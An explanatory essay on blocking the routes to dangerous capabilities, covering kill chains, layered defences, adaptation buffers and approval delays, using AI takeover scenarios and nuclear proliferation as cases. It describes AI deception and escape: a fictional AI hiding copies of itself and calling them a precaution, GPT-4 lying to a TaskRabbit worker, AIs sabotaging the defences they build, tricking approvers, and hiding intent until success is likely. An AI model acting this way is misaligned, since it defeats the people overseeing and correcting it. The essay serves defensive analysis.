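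Computer security has used this idea for years. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, divided an intrusion into seven phases, called a kill chain. The intruder picks a target, prepares a malicious file, delivers it, triggers it, installs a way back in, connects to it from outside, and only then steals or damages something. Defenders can stop the attempt by blocking any one phase. Hutchins and his colleagues concluded that, contrary to the usual view, attackers have no inherent advantage over defenders.

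Their illustration follows one group of intruders over seven months. In December, the defenders block the delivery of a malicious file and discover that it relies on a previously unknown software flaw. In March, the intruders get a file past the earlier defences by changing how they prepare and deliver it, but they use the same flaw, which the defenders can now stop. By June, the defenders have protection at most of the phases.

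The example also shows that breaking one link stops an attempt, but the intruders can come back with a different one. Hutchins and colleagues therefore wanted defences at as many phases as possible. They also relied on attackers having to reuse tools to keep costs down, which lets defenders recognise those tools. AI may weaken that advantage by making new tools cheaper to write.

Breaking one link per route is much less work than defending everything. If there are five routes with seven steps each, the defender has to block at most five of the 35 steps, and fewer if some routes share a step. But all five blocks have to hold. If each holds with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that they all hold is:

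0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A second, equally good block on each route raises the chance of stopping that route to 0.99, and the chance of stopping all five to about 0.95. So the layers that the Swiss cheese model recommends help, as long as every route has its own layers.

In Barten and Martin's worked example, a fictional logistics AI passes its safety tests, then hides copies of itself in other systems and describes them as a precaution against faults. The tests have failed to catch the danger, but security software and outside monitoring pick up the unusual activity, and people shut the AI down before it has gained much control. The later defences work because they cover the route the AI takes. If it had gained power only through legal actions that its owners welcomed, the security software might have had nothing to detect. Barten and Martin point out that nobody would have the legal right to stop an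 AI that could take over without breaking any law.

### Getting a blocked ability back

A break in a chain may not last, because an AI that lacks an ability may be able to get it from somewhere else.

#### Hiring and persuading people

An AI can pay or persuade someone to do what it can't do itself. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of an AI that is bad at physically solving Rubik's Cubes but doesn't need to learn, because it can find people to solve them for it. The post concludes that the most important skills are strategic ones, including persuasion, delegation and planning over several years. It also argues that anyone trying to control such an AI has to identify every set of capabilities that would be enough for it to escape.

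OpenAI's 2023 safety report on GPT-4 describes an early, small example of a model getting a person to do a task for it. Testers had the model ask a worker on the site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher was operating TaskRabbit for the model, so the test shows that a model could talk someone into a small favour, but not that it could run a workforce.

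In the AND/OR graph, a willing person is an extra input to the OR gate beneath almost every skill. This is a serious problem for defences that remove a skill from a model, but a smaller one for hardening. A DNA company that refuses to make a dangerous sequence will refuse whether the order comes from an AI or from someone the AI has hired.

Hiring people also requires money and a way to pay them, and they may ask questions, do the job badly or go to the police. A virologist who gets an anonymous request for help with a dangerous virus has much more reason to be suspicious than someone paid a few dollars to solve a puzzle. An AI could try to hide the purpose by dividing the work among many people, but then it has to coordinate them, and each extra person adds to the risk that someone will notice.

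A commenter on the post argued that a small AI on a laptop could be excellent at strategy and still achieve very little because it lacks resources. The author agreed that an AI counts as strategically superhuman only if it also has the resources to compete with the most capable groups of people.

#### One ability that produces the rest

An AI could also use one ability to acquire the others. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses this in its chapter on superpowers, abilities at which an AI would outdo the rest of civilisation combined. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists six superpowers.

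| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support and persuading people to let it out |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure, or escaping |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance systems and space transport |
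| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on a takeover |

An AI with very strong AI research skills, for example, might build itself the social skills it lacked. An AI with enough money could pay human researchers to improve it, and a very persuasive one might get them to do it for free. If every superpower could produce the other five, blocking five of the six would achieve very little.

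The readers who discussed the chapter disagreed about how easy such conversions would be. One described an AI that could only trade shares, but did it well enough to acquire a large part of the world's wealth. Its owners could then pay for research into a more general and more powerful AI. Another reader replied that governments would close the stock markets before letting one trader become that dominant.

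The second reader may be too confident that governments would act in time, but conversion takes time, during which other people can react. Conversion also has prerequisites. A trader needs a market that will accept its orders, and an AI researcher needs chips, unless extra labour can make up for missing computing power. Defenders may be able to block the conversion even when they can't remove the ability behind it.

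An ability must also be very strong to count as a superpower. An AI that trades as well as a good human trader will earn about as much as one, which isn't enough to buy its way to every other ability. In a review of the book, quoted in the guide, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted more generally that a large gain in intelligence would necessarily bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

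### The exchange over *AI 2027*

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin and Daniel Kokotajlo publicly argued about whether defenders could close several routes at once. They were discussing *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others had published that April. In the worse of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 wins the trust of governments, secretly spreads engineered diseases in mid-2030, and kills nearly everyone. Buterin wrote a response, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted on LessWrong with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

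Buterin accepted most of the scenario for the sake of argument, including superhuman AI within a few years. He objected that only the attacker seems to benefit from the AI. In the scenario, people cure cancer and ageing by 2029, yet a year later they are no better protected against disease than people are today.

#### Three defences

Buterin proposed fighting disease with cleaner indoor air, sensors that let people detect an infection within hours, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He estimated that these would cut transmission by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, which multiply to 18, and he gave an overall range of 10 to 20 or more. He thought this would be enough to stop even measles from spreading.

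That is true only near the top of the range. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. Dividing by 18 gives 0.7 to 1, so outbreaks would die out or barely keep going. Dividing by 10 gives 1.2 to 1.8, so the disease would still spread. An attacker could also release several diseases at once. Buterin agreed that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, but he claimed that the attack would probably not kill everyone, and that a good chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a lot to lose.

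He was more optimistic about hacking. A superintelligent bug finder would help attackers in the short term if they were the only ones who had it. But once such tools are widely available, developers can run them before releasing any code, so he expected defenders to win in the end. He added that if 100 million superintelligent copies can't write secure code for the most important systems, superintelligence must be much weaker than the scenario assumes. He supported his view with a graph of falling bug rates from an AI-written survey, which is weak evidence that the trend would hold against a new kind of attacker.

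To protect people against persuasion, he wanted them to have personal AI assistants that run on their own devices and warn them about manipulation. An assistant could help even if it were somewhat less intelligent than the manipulator. There might not be time for everyone to get one, but he thought it would matter most that politicians, officials and programmers had them.

Buterin also named three preconditions for the defence against disease. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack their defences, and it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. The second and third preconditions are his defences against hacking and persuasion, so his three defences aren't independent. If either of those two fails, the protection against disease could fail too. For example, an AI could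 persuade a government to cancel its air filters instead of designing a better virus.

#### Methods nobody listed

The AI researcher Abram Demski replied that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can think of, so defeating three named methods proves little. Kokotajlo added a fourth method, a robot army built by the world's two largest economies, which France would still face even if it secured its power grid and networks.

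The argument that an AI could use a method nobody has listed is hard to answer, because a critic can respond to each new defence by imagining another method. The argument is stronger the further the AI surpasses human experts. An AI slightly better than them will mostly use methods they can anticipate, but one far beyond them may not. Even an unfamiliar method takes energy, materials and computers, though, so a defence that withholds one of those could stop a method that nobody has thought of.

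#### Defences built by the attacker

The other reply was that the attacking AIs would also build the defences, because in the scenario the best AI systems all work together by 2030. Demski pointed out that if one of these technologies, such as air filters or secure software, stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

All the defences could then fail together, as identical valves can. Adding more companies might not solve the problem. Demski expected even hundreds of them to train their AIs in similar ways on similar data, so the AIs could all have the same fault.

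Tom Davidson, who took part in the discussion, thought people could catch this kind of sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, ask human experts for their own 50, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would act on such a warning. He argued that outsiders already have many ideas for how OpenAI could prevent a dangerous concentration of power, and OpenAI doesn't pursue most of them, but people don't agree that this proves bad intentions. Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't make the effort, though he was still more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

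Kokotajlo agreed that a rival AI on humanity's side, if it arrived early enough, could defeat any particular strategy, including a biological attack. He also thought a real conflict would be messier than the one in his scenario. He mainly worried that no such rival would exist, because the leading companies would have merged or the others would be too far behind. Davidson replied that a six-month lead matters less if factories and other infrastructure take years to build.

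Buterin's approach of closing each route could therefore work for a while if defenders have capable AI that they can trust. Without such AI, adding more defences of the same kind won't help much. Kokotajlo proposed making sure that the most powerful AI at any time is trustworthy, which would deal with all the routes at once but is much harder than installing air filters.

### Two nuclear programmes

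Governments have spent decades trying to block nuclear weapons, a dangerous capability that countries can reach by several routes. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. To enrich uranium, a country has to separate the rare, light form from the common, heavy form, which it can do in several ways. A country can also make plutonium in a reactor and then extract it from the used fuel in a chemical plant.

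#### Iraq's old-fashioned magnets

After the Gulf War in 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium with calutrons. These machines send a beam of uranium through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply and so separates them from the heavier ones. The United States had used calutrons to make uranium for its first bombs but abandoned them soon after the Second World War because they use enormous amounts of electricity.

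Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), estimated that the whole programme had cost $5 billion to $10 billion and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. They judged that the calutron plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

Export controls concentrated on more modern technology. A 1991 Los Angeles Times article explained that Iraq's scientists had avoided the difficulty of getting around those controls by choosing the method the scientific literature described most completely. The details had been public for decades. According to *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, neither Russia nor America believed any country would use such obsolete technology. Intelligence agencies also assumed they would notice such a large, power-hungry plant while it was being set up.

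Experts knew about calutrons but had dismissed them, because they judged the route by what a rich country with better options would choose. A defender who blocks the best route should expect attackers to reconsider worse ones.

One of the first aims of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors in Iraq was to trace a suspected programme that used centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate uranium by weight. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq’s Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* describes Iraq's work on centrifuges and on other methods, including separation by laser. Because Iraq was pursuing several routes at once, losing any one of them would not have ended the programme.

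The controls probably pushed Iraq towards a slower and more expensive method, and Iraq still had no bomb when the war began. But it was the war and the inspections afterwards that stopped the programme.

#### North Korea's second route

In October 1994, North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons. Inspectors stayed at the Yongbyon nuclear site to check that the existing reactor and the plant for extracting plutonium remained shut.

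The freeze on plutonium held for eight years, but during that time North Korea obtained centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and began working on enriched uranium. An earlier declaration with South Korea had banned enrichment, and the 1994 agreement referred to that declaration, but nobody was inspecting for enrichment. American officials confronted North Korea about the programme in October 2002. The agreement collapsed within months, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor.

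North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium. The discovery of its uranium program had ended the agreement that stopped it from producing plutonium. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said contained 2,000 working centrifuges.

By blocking one route, the freeze delayed North Korea substantially, though not permanently. The country made no new plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years, and it never finished two much larger reactors that it had been building in 1994.

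#### Controlling the material

Calutrons, centrifuges and reactors are alternative ways to produce fissile material. Every nuclear weapon needs that material, so it is a much better target for controls than any one method of producing it.

How much that helps depends on the attacker. A terrorist group can't build a calutron plant, so it would have to steal or buy material that already exists. Governments know where most of that material is, and guarding it well blocks nearly every route the group has.

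Guarding existing stocks of fissile material isn't enough, because a state can make its own. Iraq had some highly enriched uranium as reactor fuel, which the IAEA was already checking before the Gulf War. Finding it again was a primary objective for the inspectors in 1991. They accounted for it, but that would not have stopped Iraq's calutrons from enriching more uranium. To control fissile material in a country that can make it, inspectors also have to detect production by whatever method the country uses.

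Inspectors have since become better at detecting secret nuclear work. After Iraq, the IAEA began to wipe surfaces at nuclear sites and analyse the dust. Particles of enriched uranium or plutonium can reveal secret work, whether they came from a calutron, a centrifuge or a process that the inspectors have never seen. Because the test detects the product, inspectors don't need a complete list of the methods, but they do need access to the right building, which North Korea has refused since 2009.

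### Finding a step that every route shares

Fissile material is a convincing shared step because physics requires it. A nuclear explosion is a chain reaction, and only a few materials can sustain one fast enough. This requirement follows from what a nuclear weapon is, so it applies to every possible bomb programme, including those nobody has thought of.

Some requirements hold however clever the model or attacker is. A model can't run a copy of itself without its weights and a computer, because that is what running a copy means. An attacker can't release a virus without having the physical virus. A requirement that people have found only by comparing known examples is much less reliable, since the next example may not share it.

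A study at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found a shared step in the second way. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team examined whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or changes to the climate, and concluded that it would be very hard but not impossible. In all three cases, the AI would need four things:

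- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after human society had collapsed

The team concluded that the AI would fail if it lacked any one of these. If so, each is a cut set on its own.

*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objected that the team had given no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to those three methods. It also challenged the choice of extinction as the outcome, since an AI that wants power doesn't have to kill everyone to get it. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. Once an AI was in control, it would have as long as it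 liked to do anything else.

This second objection is the stronger one, because a step required for extinction may not be required for losing control. An AI could take control without intending to kill anybody and while still depending on people to run the power stations, which would remove the first and fourth items from the list. The third may not be necessary even for extinction, since an AI with enough robots to manage without people might not have to persuade anyone to help. Control over physical systems is the most plausible required step of the four, but there are so many such systems that it is more like a category of routes than a single step.

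The routes to a broad outcome generally share fewer steps that a defender can block than the routes to a narrow one. Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, but there are ways to destroy a city without a nuclear weapon. Every AI takeover requires an AI running on some computer, but a defender can't switch off all computers. Blocking is therefore more promising for a specific outcome, such as the theft of one company's model weights, than for takeover in general.

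#### Estimating what is missing

If the outcome itself doesn't imply the requirement, defenders have to rely on lists of routes to that outcome, and those lists are still poor. Chin found few concrete, step-by-step accounts of how today's AI systems could cause a catastrophe. Without the steps, nobody can check whether two routes share one.

No method can prove that such a list is complete, but there is a way to estimate how much is missing. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many bugs remain after two people have inspected a program separately. Two teams could do this with routes. If each team finds 20 and 16 of them are the same, the estimated total is:

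20 × 20 / 16 = 25

The teams have found 24 different routes between them, so about one is probably missing. If they had found only 5 routes in common, the estimated total would be 80, and they would have found just 35 of them. A defender should not then rely on blocking a step merely because it appears in all 35.

The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every route is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold for experts with the same training, and the errors tend to make the list look more complete than it is. In 1990, two teams of Western weapons experts might both have left out calutrons, and the calculation would not have shown that anything was missing. Including people with different backgrounds would help, as would asking them specifically for routes that are slow, expensive or out of date.

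## Mitigations that are incomplete or late

Even when defenders find a step that every route shares, their block may miss some attempts or come after attackers have already taken that step.

An imperfect block on one capability still limits the capabilities that depend on it. If B needs A, B can't be more likely than A, so a measure that cuts the chance of getting A to 1% also keeps the chance of getting B, or anything that needs B, at or below 1%. But that 1% is often the chance of success on a single attempt, and many attackers can try again.

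### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability *p* = 1% of succeeding, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A defence that cuts *p* to 0.1% lowers this to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. An attacker can therefore offset a tenfold drop in *p* by making ten times as many attempts.

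A lot of extra work for a person may only mean a larger computing bill for an AI. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the Zero Energy test network cost about $50. At that price, 1,000 runs would cost $50,000, which many criminal gangs could afford.

The formula assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of success, which isn't always true. "99% effective" could mean that a defence stops 99 of every 100 attempts, whoever makes them, or that it always stops 99 of every 100 attackers and never stops the other one. In the second case, trying again doesn't help an attacker. Chatbot filters are closer to the first case, because a user can keep rewording a request. A repaired software flaw is closer to the second, although the attacker can look for a machine without the repair.

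Attackers also can't keep trying if their failures get them caught. Suppose each failed attempt ends the campaign with probability *d*, because the police arrest the attacker or the developer shuts down the AI. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then:

p / (p + d − pd)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, the attacker's chance of success is about 17%. With p = 0.1%, it is about 2%. Without any detection, a patient attacker would almost certainly succeed in both cases, so even fairly weak detection makes a partial block much more valuable. An attacker can get around this by using many separate accounts, so that losing one doesn't end the campaign.

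### Layers that fail together

Defenders can also put several imperfect measures in a row. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divided protection against extinction into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps some people alive and able to recover. A risk has to get through all three, so:

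probability of extinction = c × g × e

Here *c* is the chance that prevention fails, *g* is the chance that response fails once prevention has failed, and *e* is the chance that resilience fails once the other two have failed.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves their product. Suppose *c* is 10%, *g* is 50% and *e* is 20%, so the product is 1%. Lowering *c* by five percentage points halves the product to 0.5%, while lowering *g* by five points only reduces it to 0.9%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times each probability can be halved for the same money. A probability close to 100% is usually a poor target. For example, if a large asteroid hits the Earth, little can stop the damage from becoming global, so it makes more sense to spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

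The first improvements to a layer are usually the cheapest, so a large enough budget should be split across all three layers, but a small one may be better spent on just one.

When a dangerous capability depends on a simpler one, later mitigations act after the simpler step has succeeded. If an AI has copied itself onto other people's computers, for example, prevention has failed, but people may still be able to find and delete the copies. They have more chances to intervene if the harm grows through many small steps, as an epidemic does, and acting early helps most. If the harm grows in one or two large jumps, they have very few chances, but blocking even one jump can stop most of the damage.

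In the formula, *g* and *e* apply to cases where the earlier layers have already failed. Testing each layer separately and multiplying the results therefore gives the wrong answer if the layers share a weakness.

Three independent layers that each fail in 10% of tests together let through 0.1% of attacks. If half of each layer's failures have the same cause, such as a stolen administrator password that switches off all three, each layer still fails in 10% of tests, but about 5% of attacks get through, 50 times as many. Adding a fourth layer that the same password switches off would hardly reduce the risk, but preventing half of the password thefts would roughly halve it.

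Cotton-Barratt and colleagues left such interactions out of their calculation, but they discuss events that weaken several defences at once. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to Tenerife, and the crowding prevented staff from keeping taxiing planes off the runway. They also warn against using computers to store the plans for a power cut.

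Shared weaknesses matter more when the threat is intelligent than when it is something like an asteroid, because a person or an AI can study the defences and look for a weakness that disables all of them, such as a shared password.

### The adaptation buffer

A defence can also be strong enough but arrive late. How much time defenders have depends on how quickly a capability spreads after it first appears.

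Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain that capabilities spread because cheaper chips and better algorithms keep lowering the cost of training a model to a given standard. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

This has two consequences. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given capability each year. The "performance effect" is that the same money buys a better model, so the biggest spenders usually stay ahead. A dangerous capability would therefore probably appear first at a large developer, then at companies with moderate budgets, and eventually on an individual's computer. Pilz and colleagues call the time before the capability reaches malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period".

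In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) calls this period an adaptation buffer. She argues that defenders should use it to prepare, because they can't keep a fixed level of capability out of circulation forever. She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

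Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but describes them as "at least somewhat enforceable" because nuclear weapons depend on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium. A model that people can copy and run at home has no such bottleneck.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread, for example by keeping the newest models private for a time. The other is to forecast a capability before it arrives, so that preparations can start earlier. These preparations include training the staff of power and water companies, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems that detect outbreaks, and many of them don't involve AI. Bernardi and colleagues also want more of such preparation, as a complement to restrictions on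 the models.

Pilz and colleagues add that the leading developers could use their better models for defence, as Anthropic later did with Project Glasswing. But even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed. The developers' advantage also shrinks once better models are no more useful for the task, although a large developer could still run more copies than an attacker. And defensive AI may need permission to act inside sensitive networks or read private messages, which people may reasonably refuse.

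Defenders can lose the buffer entirely if a company publishes a model's weights or someone steals them. They lose part of it if the developer doesn't notice what its model can do. Some dangerous capabilities may never be exclusive to large developers. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation to train as GPT-3.

#### How long the buffer is now

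The gap between the best open and closed models roughly indicates how long the buffer lasts. Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. The gap was larger for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a UK government estimate of four to seven months.

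Public benchmarks may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

These figures compare models that are available. A company may have had a capability internally for months before releasing it, but that time helps other defenders only if the company tells them. However, an attacker can often use a closed model as soon as it is on sale, so the buffer also depends on the model's safeguards holding.

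Models keep improving while defenders prepare. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found, they would nearly quadruple in seven months and grow about a hundredfold in two years, from 27 hours to more than a year of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current growth rate, an error of that size would change the date when models reach a given horizon by more than four months, which is about as long as the general gap between open and closed models.

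Toner doesn't estimate how long her proposed defences would take, but past efforts give some idea.

| Defence | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Repairing half of the critical flaws that attackers were exploiting | About 55 days |
| Agreeing on an international standard | Usually about three years |
| Cutting memory errors from 76% to 24% of Android's security flaws | Five years |
| Requiring every US supplier to screen DNA orders | Still not done 16 years after the first voluntary guidance |

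Only the repairs can comfortably be finished within a buffer of four to seven months, and only by the faster half of organisations. If organisations repaired half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, they would take six months to repair 90% and a year to repair 99%. The slowest organisations would probably take longer still.

The other three defences would have to start years before the capability appears, so forecasting is more useful than a short delay in releasing a model. Two extra months would help a company install updates but would make almost no difference to a five-year project.

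### A simulation of mandatory delays

Defenders can also try to slow the AI itself, for example by requiring a person to approve certain actions. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how much this would slow a very intelligent agent.

Luuk, of Pfizer and the University of Tartu, argues that an agent's impact depends on its intelligence, its knowledge, and what it has the access and authority to do. Intelligence helps an agent choose what to try, but the agent still has to find out whether its ideas work, which in many fields requires slow physical experiments.

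#### How it works

The simulated agent searches for discoveries that improve its abilities. One hundred hypotheses might help, and the agent can test some only after confirming others, much as a chemist can't test a new drug before learning how to make it. How much a discovery helps also depends on which others the agent has made. In most scenarios, Luuk added hundreds of useless hypotheses, because most scientific ideas don't lead to discoveries.

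At each step, the agent chooses one of the hypotheses it can currently test. With probability β, which represents its intelligence, it chooses the best one. Otherwise it chooses at random. A test takes the same time whoever runs it. If the hypothesis helps, the agent keeps it and can then test others that depended on it. If not, the agent discards it and has wasted the time.

Luuk compared five agents:

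- a "random" agent (β = 0.0009)
- a "naive" agent (0.009)
- a "regular" agent (0.1)
- a "superintelligent" agent (0.9)
- an "oracle" that always makes the best immediate choice (1)

Five agents each ran 100 times in each of six scenarios, for a total of 3,000 runs. In two of the scenarios, one digital and one physical, agents need authorisation to test ten of the hypotheses that have the most others depending on them. The requirement makes a test take 20 times as long in the digital scenario and five times as long in the physical one.

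#### The limit on the speedup

Luuk also derived a limit on how much intelligence can speed up the search. If a fraction *r* of the available hypotheses would help, an agent's chance of choosing a helpful one is:

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

The speedup from a less intelligent agent to a more intelligent one is the ratio of their chances:

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

For the superintelligent and regular agents, *M* is about 1.7 when half of the hypotheses would help and 8.3 when only 1% would. As *r*, the fraction that would help, approaches zero, *M* approaches 0.9/0.1 = 9 but never exceeds it.

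This limit follows from how Luuk defines intelligence. β can't exceed 1, so the limit depends mostly on the value chosen for the weaker agent. Against the random agent, the limit is 1,000 instead of 9. The formula therefore shows that choosing tests better has limited value when each test takes a fixed time. It doesn't show that a real superintelligence would be at most nine times as fast as people.

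#### The six scenarios

The table gives the average time each agent took to make its last useful discovery. One unit is the time of a digital test.

| Scenario | Random agent | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speedup, random to superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots: the agent starts with 70% of the knowledge, and there are no added useless hypotheses | 22.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.9 |
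| Disaster waiting to happen: the same, with three useless hypotheses for each real one | 300 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 22.8 |
| Digital: the agent starts with 10% of the knowledge, with nine useless hypotheses for each real one | 814 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 77.2 |
| Digital with authorisation | 927 | 146 | 51.5 | 18.0 |
| Physical: like the digital scenario, but each test takes 100 units and the discoveries affect each other more | 80,626 | 8,753 | 979 | 82.4 |
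| Physical with authorisation | 79,062 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 42.8 |

Requiring authorisation cuts the speedup from 77.2 to 18.0 in the digital scenario and from 82.4 to 42.8 in the physical one. Luuk concludes that authorisation steps slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. The superintelligent agent wastes so little time on bad ideas that it spends most of its time waiting for authorisation. It also leaves the slow tests that need authorisation until last.

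In the digital scenario, authorisation adds 41 time units for the superintelligent agent, 56 for the regular one and 113 for the random one. The superintelligent agent has the smallest delay in absolute terms but the largest relative to its time without authorisation. Even with authorisation, the superintelligent agent finishes sooner than the regular agent does without it, in both the digital and the physical scenario.

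If a digital test took an hour, authorisation would increase the time the superintelligent agent needs from about 10 hours to two days. For the physical version, the time would increase from 41 days to 77. An extra month could help defenders, but two days would leave them little time to organise a response.

Authorisation doesn't prevent anything in the simulation either. All the agents reach about the same final level, after confirming roughly 9 to 12 hypotheses on average, and differ only in how long they take. This is partly because nobody refuses a request. A real official could refuse, which would turn the delay into a block, but a real agent could also trick the official or hack the approval system, which might remove the delay.

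The first two scenarios show why the speedup is a poor measure of danger. Adding useless hypotheses raises the speedup from 1.9 to 22.8, even though the superintelligent agent gets slightly slower, because the random agent slows down much more.

Luuk also claims that starting with less knowledge makes even superintelligent agents take longer. The table doesn't clearly support this. The superintelligent agent finishes sooner in the digital scenario, where it starts with 10% of the knowledge, than in either scenario where it starts with 70%, though the scenarios also differ in other ways. In a separate comparison that held the other settings fixed, Luuk found that less knowledge increased the time taken, but the paper doesn't include the figures.

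#### What the model leaves out

Luuk describes the simulation as a minimal model that tests the argument's logic and doesn't try to reproduce real AI systems. It leaves out competition between developers and the possibility of gaining knowledge by reasoning alone. It also keeps the time per test fixed, although a better instrument could make every later experiment faster. Luuk considers the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption.

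The agents' intelligence, β, is also fixed, so no agent gets better at choosing what to test. This weakens Luuk's argument that the model captures self-improvement on a small scale because some discoveries make many others possible.

The most important exception is the purely digital domain, where tests can be fast and an agent may be able to act as soon as it gets access. Luuk's examples are moving money at machine speed and reconfiguring cloud computers with someone's login details. The suggested remedy is to "put physics in the loop", for instance by requiring a physical key or several people's approval. Luuk concedes that if every complex system has a flaw that leads to critical access, and a superintelligence can always find it, then restricting control is futile and people would have to rely on the AI having safe goals.

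### Whether delay is worth having

A measure that doesn't neutralise a capability can still be worth having if it makes attacks harder to carry out, makes them easier to detect or gives defenders time.

Raising the cost of an attack works best against attackers who want money. Suppose a successful attack is worth $1 million and each attempt costs $50. Attacking is profitable on average if more than one attempt in 20,000 succeeds. If defenders raise the cost to $5,000 per attempt, more than one in 200 has to succeed. But costs at this level won't deter a terrorist who doesn't need to make a profit, or a state with a large budget.

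Approval steps can make detection easier because they give someone a reason to look. If an AI has to wait two days for access to a power company's control system, an engineer can ask why it made the request. This doesn't help if the engineer approves every request. Luuk warns that companies have a commercial incentive to remove steps that slow their systems down, so a written rule may not last.

A partial block is most useful if it delays an attack long enough for people to find a permanent solution. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that someone carries out a particular attack, and a partial block cuts this to 1%. Over ten years, the block reduces the chance of at least one attack from 65% to about 10%, which is very useful if people find a permanent solution by then. If they never do, the chance over a century is 63% even with the block.

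A delay can have lasting benefits if people use it to prepare. A company that uses a few extra months to repair its software keeps the repairs after attackers catch up, so the delay ends up blocking attacks on that company through those flaws. Extra months before an engineered virus appears help less if nobody uses them to develop a vaccine or improve ventilation.

Toner thinks the buffers could be too short, especially if several threats arrive within a few years, but she still considers them a better focus than trying to restrict access forever. That seems right for most kinds of misuse, since a longer buffer also gives people a chance to learn from small attacks before a large one.

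She doesn't apply the argument to AI takeover, where people might not get a second chance. An AI that wanted control could also behave well until its chance of success was high, rather than keep making attempts with a 1% chance, so there would be no failed attempts to detect. A delay would then help mostly by giving people more time to find out what the AI wants and to limit what it can reach.
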